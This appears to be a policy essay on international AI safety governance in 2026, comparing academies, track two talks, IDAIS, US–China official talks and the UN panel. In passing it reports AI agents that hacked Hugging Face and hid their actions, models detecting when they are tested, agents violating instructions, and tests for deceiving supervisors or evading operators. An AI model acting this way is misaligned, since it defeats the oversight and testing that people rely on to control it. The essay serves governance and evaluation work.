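Eight days later, six American companies signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have outsiders assess their safety practices, and have a committee of directors receive the results. The commitments are voluntary and go little further than what leading companies had already promised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

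About 400 scientists from 34 countries made more specific demands in an open letter on 13 October. They wanted developers to initially keep models capable of cyberattacks off outside networks, and an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually be public. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, but Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with them, did not. He argues that the incidents mostly show poor engineering rather than a threat to humanity, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

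No national academy seems to have responded publicly as an institution by early December, although some of the Royal Society's members had asked it to. On 16 September, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, as they announced in *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). An OpenAI model had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The signatories argued that systems this good at mathematics were probably about as good at hacking or developing biological weapons. They asked the Society to tell the government and the media that the situation was an emergency. Almost 200 researchers eventually signed, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*.

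Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check proofs and so give a model endless practice. Such practice is much harder to arrange for work on pathogens. But the signatories were right about hacking, as the July incidents had already shown. The Society does not seem to have answered them in public, though it may have replied privately or spoken to ministers.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, responded by listing five priority threats, including loss of human control, and urging governments to adopt binding rules and set up international testing, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. The institute is not an academy, and it employs its own AI researchers.

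### Research networks and unofficial talks

The International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, or AIR Net, began in 2025 under an alliance of science organisations that CAS helped to found. Its chairs are Yi Zeng of CAS, who also took part in the Austrian-led study of digital ethics, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The network plans joint research on AI safety and other subjects. So far it has published a statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), in which the chairs write that researchers should report ethical risks promptly and help turn evidence into policy. The network is international, but 22 of its 30 expert members work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong.

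The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have held track two talks on AI and security since October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds and published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The teams met quietly in neutral countries, and two foundations funded the talks. They agreed early on that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported in 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024.

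The talks may have helped bring about the presidents' agreement. The American government had already adopted the principle for its own weapons in 2022, so the idea did not have to come from the experts. The talks may have mattered more by showing officials that the Chinese side could accept the principle.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists who work on AI itself. In March 2024 they met in Beijing and agreed on red lines. According to IDAIS, they wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks. The next day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials. The organisers said the officials were enthusiastic. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research.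 A researcher from Anthropic signed the statement from the next meeting, in Venice.

### Official talks and scientific assessments

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, called it "shambolic" because the two sides had prepared badly and arrived with different expectations (Hass and Edelman (2026), in *From Geneva*). After the presidents' nuclear agreement that November, the governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart the talks, and the first session took place in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

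The main result is the agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. The governments have not publicly defined an incident or named the contacts on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report accidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, described similar questions for the November talks, such as which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control and how quickly each side must report them.

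In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session on AI was due on 27 November. No public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December.

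Two other groups assess the evidence on AI without negotiating anything. One is Yoshua Bengio's team, which published the 220-page second International AI Safety Report in February 2026, according to Transformer's piece *Yoshua Bengio*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the report's advisory panel, ZDNet Korea reported. The report warned that testing models before release is getting harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

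The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members appointed by the General Assembly. At their first meeting, in March 2026, the secretary-general told them that they serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company (Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). In a preliminary report published by July, the panel found that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that evidence of AI agents violating instructions was accumulating, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

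### Five possible advantages of academies

Academies outlast governments, so they can provide continuity. The best evidence is that the US National Academy of Sciences (NAS) kept up its nuclear talks with Moscow through the collapse of the Soviet Union. No two academies have yet kept up a regular dialogue on AI, but Brookings and Tsinghua have continued theirs under Trump, Biden and Trump again, including the two years when the governments did not formally discuss AI risks. Hass recalls some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden improvements, so a pair of academies that meets once and stops will probably miss those improvements. In theory, an academy's dialogue is safer than a think tank's, which can lose its foundation money, but the NAS has money problems of its own.

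An academy's endorsement carries more weight than a list of individual signatures. The 42 mathematicians could have written to the prime minister, but they wrote to Nurse because they thought the Society would have more influence. The best example on AI is the G20 academies' 2024 request for intergovernmental oversight, which the American and Chinese academies both approved. Two years later, the American and Chinese governments did not join the leaders' declaration, which made a similar but more detailed request. The academies had agreed in principle to something their governments would not sign.

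An institution's signature is also much harder to get than an individual's, because individuals can sign without waiting for colleagues who disagree. Hinton and Bengio are Fellows of the Royal Society, while LeCun belongs to the NAS, so academies contain both sides of the argument over the October letter. An academy president who called AI an emergency would be speaking for members who think it isn't one. That is a decent reason to be careful, but it does not explain saying nothing, since an academy could still explain what its members dispute and what evidence would settle it.

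Academies also deliver their advice to heads of government in scheduled meetings, as the G7 academies did with President Macron and Prime Minister Takaichi in 2026. Most scientists who sign open letters don't have that access. But little of the academies' AI advice appeared in summit texts, and the G7 does not include China. The IDAIS scientists have taken their proposals directly to Chinese officials and company executives, who could act on them. Official talks have better access than either group. R. David Edelman, who represents the American side in the Brookings talks, says that experts outside government can only hope to contribute better ideas.

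Academies' international reach is less of an advantage than it was a few years ago. Their networks cover most of the world, but the UN panel also has members from every region, and the 400 scientists came from 34 countries. Even Russia takes part in AIR Net, through a professor at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations.

Academies still have the advantage of covering many disciplines. It takes a virologist to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a dangerous virus, and an electrical engineer to judge an attack on a power grid. AI companies and safety institutes hire such people, but academies already have thousands of them as members. However, academies have seldom used them this way. Their AI statements contain little about biology, although biologists are among their largest groups of members.

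Finally, academies can reach scientists who work for a state. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to meet without harming their employers or their chances of future travel. A CAS employee can more easily show a superior an invitation from one national academy to another than an invitation from an American advocacy group. Yi Zeng of CAS signed the first three IDAIS statements as well as chairing AIR Net, so foreigners who want his views don't need an academy to arrange a meeting. An academy would add more by inviting his less famous colleagues. It would still miss many of the people who matter most, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, not CAS institutes, build China's leading models.

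### Four weaknesses

The G7 and G20 academies write for yearly summits. An accident in July would normally not be covered until the following year's G7 statements, and by then companies will have replaced the model involved. The International AI Safety Report judged even a thorough annual review too slow and added an update in October 2025, between its first two editions. The UN panel took about four months from its first meeting to its first report.

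But academies could move faster if they wanted to. In November 2026, five months after the Évian summit, the G7 academies issued a statement on their own independence. They could presumably have issued one on the AI incidents too, so their calendar is a poor excuse, although a text on AI would have been harder to agree on than one defending academies.

Wording gets weaker as more institutions have to approve it. The IDAIS scientists drew their red lines in March 2024. A month later, the G7 academies wrote that society should draw red lines, but they didn't propose any. The agents that hacked Hugging Face plainly did something the IDAIS scientists had wanted to rule out, but the academies' statement has no red lines to judge them against.

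This comparison is slightly unfair to the academies. People who reject the idea of red lines can stay away from an IDAIS meeting, so its statements reflect the views of a self-selected group. Governments also weaken their texts. The leaders who signed the September declaration asked UN members only to "explore" an international institution. A vague sentence that academies from rival countries approve may still be useful if somebody then works out the details.

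Academies also have no regular access to models that companies have not released. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release. Even the institute can lose access. The Trump administration blocked its early access until 11 October. An academy could ask for similar access, but it would need permanent staff who could use it and keep secrets. The UN panel and the track two groups lack this access too. The lack of access matters most for evaluation, because the dangerous model may be one that a company has not yet released.

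Few academy members build frontier AI, partly because the engineers who train large models are often young and publish little. The Royal Society's members include Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, but neither trains models day to day. IDAIS has brought in working researchers from AI companies, and the UN panel includes Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind.

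Independence from AI companies can also be an asset. The mathematicians stated in their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them had any significant involvement with such companies. Barral told journalists in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, a journalist on the panel who does not work for an AI company, also criticised apocalyptic talk, so Barral's view need not reflect her job. But readers will wonder whether it does, and an academy can avoid this problem by having company researchers give evidence and other people write the report.

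### The channels compared

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialist groups know the most about frontier AI, while governments have the power to act. The table shows this gap.

| Channel | Participants | Authority | Speed | Technical depth on frontier AI | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academies | Elected scientists from all fields | Can commit only themselves | Usually months to a year per text | Low so far | Joint statements and meeting notes |
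| AIR Net | Researchers, mostly at Chinese institutions | None | Too new to judge | Potentially high | Statement on researchers' duties |
| Brookings and Tsinghua | Security experts, including former officials | None, so governments can disown the results | About two rounds a year | Moderate, mainly on security | Reports on terminology |
| IDAIS | AI scientists and some company staff | Personal reputation | One or two meetings a year | High | Red lines and safety proposals |
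| US–China official talks | Government officials | Can commit governments | Two-year gap, then rapid progress in 2026 | Unclear | Agreement on an incident channel |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts | Advisory | Yearly, with updates | High, without private access to models | Review of the evidence |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Advisory, with a UN mandate | First report in four months | Fairly high | Assessment for UN members |

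Academies have better official standing than IDAIS but know less about frontier AI, and governments can ignore them as easily as they ignore the UN panel. Another general statement about AI risk therefore looks like a poor use of their time, since the UN panel and Bengio's report already describe the risks in more detail. Academies could contribute more through narrower work that needs patience, knowledge from many fields, and a partner whom the other country's officials will tolerate.

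### Tasks that would suit academies

A shared glossary would be the easiest place to start. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported in May 2026 that Xiao has called for dialogue on terminology and frameworks for classifying risks. Her centre and Brookings already have a good method. For their first six terms, which included autonomy and lethality, they set the two governments' published definitions side by side so that each side could see what the other meant, without trying to force a common definition.

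Academies could extend this work to terms used in civilian AI safety, such as "incident", "loss of control" and "formal guarantee", and to languages beyond English and Chinese. This suggestion is an inference, since nobody seems to have proposed it. The officials planning the incident channel need a definition of "incident" now. The nuclear glossary took decades of talks, but academies could publish definitions of twenty terms within a few months and add others later.

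A joint study of evaluation methods has more support. In June 2026, CAS asked the other BRICS academies for shared evaluation of AI systems. Xiao wants the US and Chinese governments to form a technical working group that meets regularly and covers evaluation methods, among other subjects. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests that the two countries share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as evading a human operator. Bessent also expected officials to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

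Such work carries risks, because explaining how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to explaining how to create it. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, worry that experts could leak knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, or reveal how advanced their own country already is. They think experts can still safely discuss how to organise rigorous evaluations, and even technical details of tests for abilities that would help an AI evade oversight. Sheehan's rough rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, a country should probably want its adversaries to have it.

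Open models would let academies begin testing without any company's permission. This is also an inference. The NAS and CAS would choose a model that anyone can download, and teams in each country would test it separately for, say, attempts to deceive a supervisor. They would then compare results and work out the reasons for any differences. By mid-2026, leading open models were close enough to the most advanced American models to make the exercise worthwhile. The two academies would have to design the tests together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned that China would not accept a passive role in evaluation frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

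An academy committee could also study a few of the 2026 accidents in depth, as the American academies did with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The 400 scientists who proposed a register of incidents did not ask academies to run it, and a permanent technical body would probably do that better. LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is partly about facts that a committee could check, such as whether ordinary security measures would have stopped the agents, and whether the agents hid their actions because of a badly written instruction or for some other reason. The committee would need the companies' logs, which the companies might refuse to give to an academy acting alone. But an American government department could ask the NAS for the study and press the companies to cooperate.

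Scientists from rival countries need somewhere to meet for any of this to happen. Xiao proposes online platforms or meetings in third countries. Academies would be natural hosts, although she does not suggest them. Singapore may be a good location because its engineering academy has already discussed AI governance with its Chinese counterpart, its government signed the September declaration, and its AI safety institute develops evaluation tools.
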